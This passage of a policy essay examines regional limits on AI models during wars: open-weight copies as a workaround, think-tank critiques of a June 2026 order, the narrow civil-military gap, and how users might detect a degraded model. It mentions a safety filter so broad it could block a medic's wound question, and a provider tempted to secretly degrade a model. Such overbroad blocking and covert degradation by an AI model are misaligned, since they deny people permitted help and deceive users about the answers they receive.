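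The more likely way around a regional limit is to download an open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep copies of such models on their own computers, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, so that losing access to an American model would weaken their capabilities but not remove them. They compare open-weight models to encryption software in the 1990s, when American export controls failed because anyone could copy the code.

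The Peterson Institute for International Economics, a research group in Washington, criticised the June order in *Fable of the Mythos Saga: Ad Hoc US AI Model Controls Could Help China*, published in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on it to argue that restricting models by letter, without explanation, creates uncertainty, pushes users towards rival systems and punishes allies along with enemies. They also cite its warning that China could hold back its own later models, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests, so countries that rely on Chinese models as a backup may lose access to newer ones.

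The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries may turn to Chinese AI if Washington can withhold American AI at will. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance* blames the lack of a federal AI law for the government's "ad hoc legal contortions".

Such orders plausibly push users towards China, but how many is unknown. Chinese models were already spreading for reasons unrelated to the June order. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found them in wide use across the American economy, and attributed this to their low cost, ease of customisation and performance close to that of the best models. The order lasted 19 days, and any change in what governments buy will take years to show.

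A limit confined to one war zone would alarm fewer customers than an order covering all foreigners. But neighbouring countries would notice it, and so would any government that could imagine its own country becoming the next war zone. Publishing criteria and an end date, both of which the June letter lacked, would be easy for the provider and would address part of the complaint.

### Where the comparison with satellites and maps breaks down

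Most of the older limits relied on a difference between what soldiers and civilians need, but with AI models that difference is often missing. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, call the gap between civilian and military uses of AI "unusually small". They list military tools for planning and writing reports, tasks that offices do too. A model that translates an intercepted order can also translate a patient's description of chest pain, and a provider cannot make it worse at one without making it worse at the other.

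Limits by subject work better than limits by region, because few civilians need to write an attack on a browser or grow a pathogen. But people defending a hospital's network ask many of the same questions as people attacking it.

The second difference is that an AI model's loss of quality is hidden from its users. Anyone can see that a satellite image is blurred, and the Pentagon announced its GPS error. A weaker model writes as fluently and confidently as a strong one, so a doctor who gets a wrong dose from it cannot see that anything has changed. Anthropic avoided this in June by telling users when it switched them to a weaker model. A provider that wanted to mislead an enemy would be tempted to say nothing.

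Secretly degrading a model would mostly mislead people other than its intended targets. An army can test the model against known answers, much as differential GPS stations checked GPS against their known positions. Suppose that a model normally gets 90 per cent of a set of test questions right and the degraded version gets 80 per cent. About 70 questions are enough to detect the drop four times out of five, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and a clerk could ask them in an afternoon. A nurse with one question about one patient cannot run such a test. The hackers of 2025 already had to check Claude's work by hand because it sometimes invented results, so bad answers would have slowed them down but probably not deceived them.

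The third difference is that AI models change faster than satellites did. The American limit on satellite images of Israel could stay at 2 metres for more than two decades because satellites improved slowly and foreign competitors took years to appear. A limit that named a particular AI model or level of ability would be out of date within a year. Officials would have to revise it several times during a war as long as Ukraine's, and each revision would risk cutting off the wrong people.

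### What people in the region would lose

There is much less public evidence on how people in war zones use AI than on the models themselves. The best-documented civilian users are people who defend computer networks. Woodward and Rogoyski cite security companies that say AI has cut the time to investigate an intrusion from hours to minutes, but these companies sell the service, and the figure is not specific to countries at war.

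For everyone else there are mainly signs of demand, such as Ukraine's appeal to OpenAI to open ChatGPT to its people. ChatGPT is now available in several countries at war, but its availability does not show what people there use it for. They probably use it for translation, medical questions and help with official forms, but that guess is a poor basis for setting a threshold.

Some losses are easier to predict from how the filters work. Fable 5's biology filter was so broad at launch that a medic asking about an infected wound could have set it off. A reporter who asks which weapon made a crater is asking nearly the same thing as an artillery officer checking a strike. A stricter regional setting would catch the medic and the reporter more often, in the place where their questions are most urgent.

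Only providers could measure in advance how many medical, legal and translation requests a regional limit would stop. They can see which requests come from a region, at least for services whose traffic they keep, and could run a stricter classifier for a week without blocking anything, counting the requests it would have stopped.
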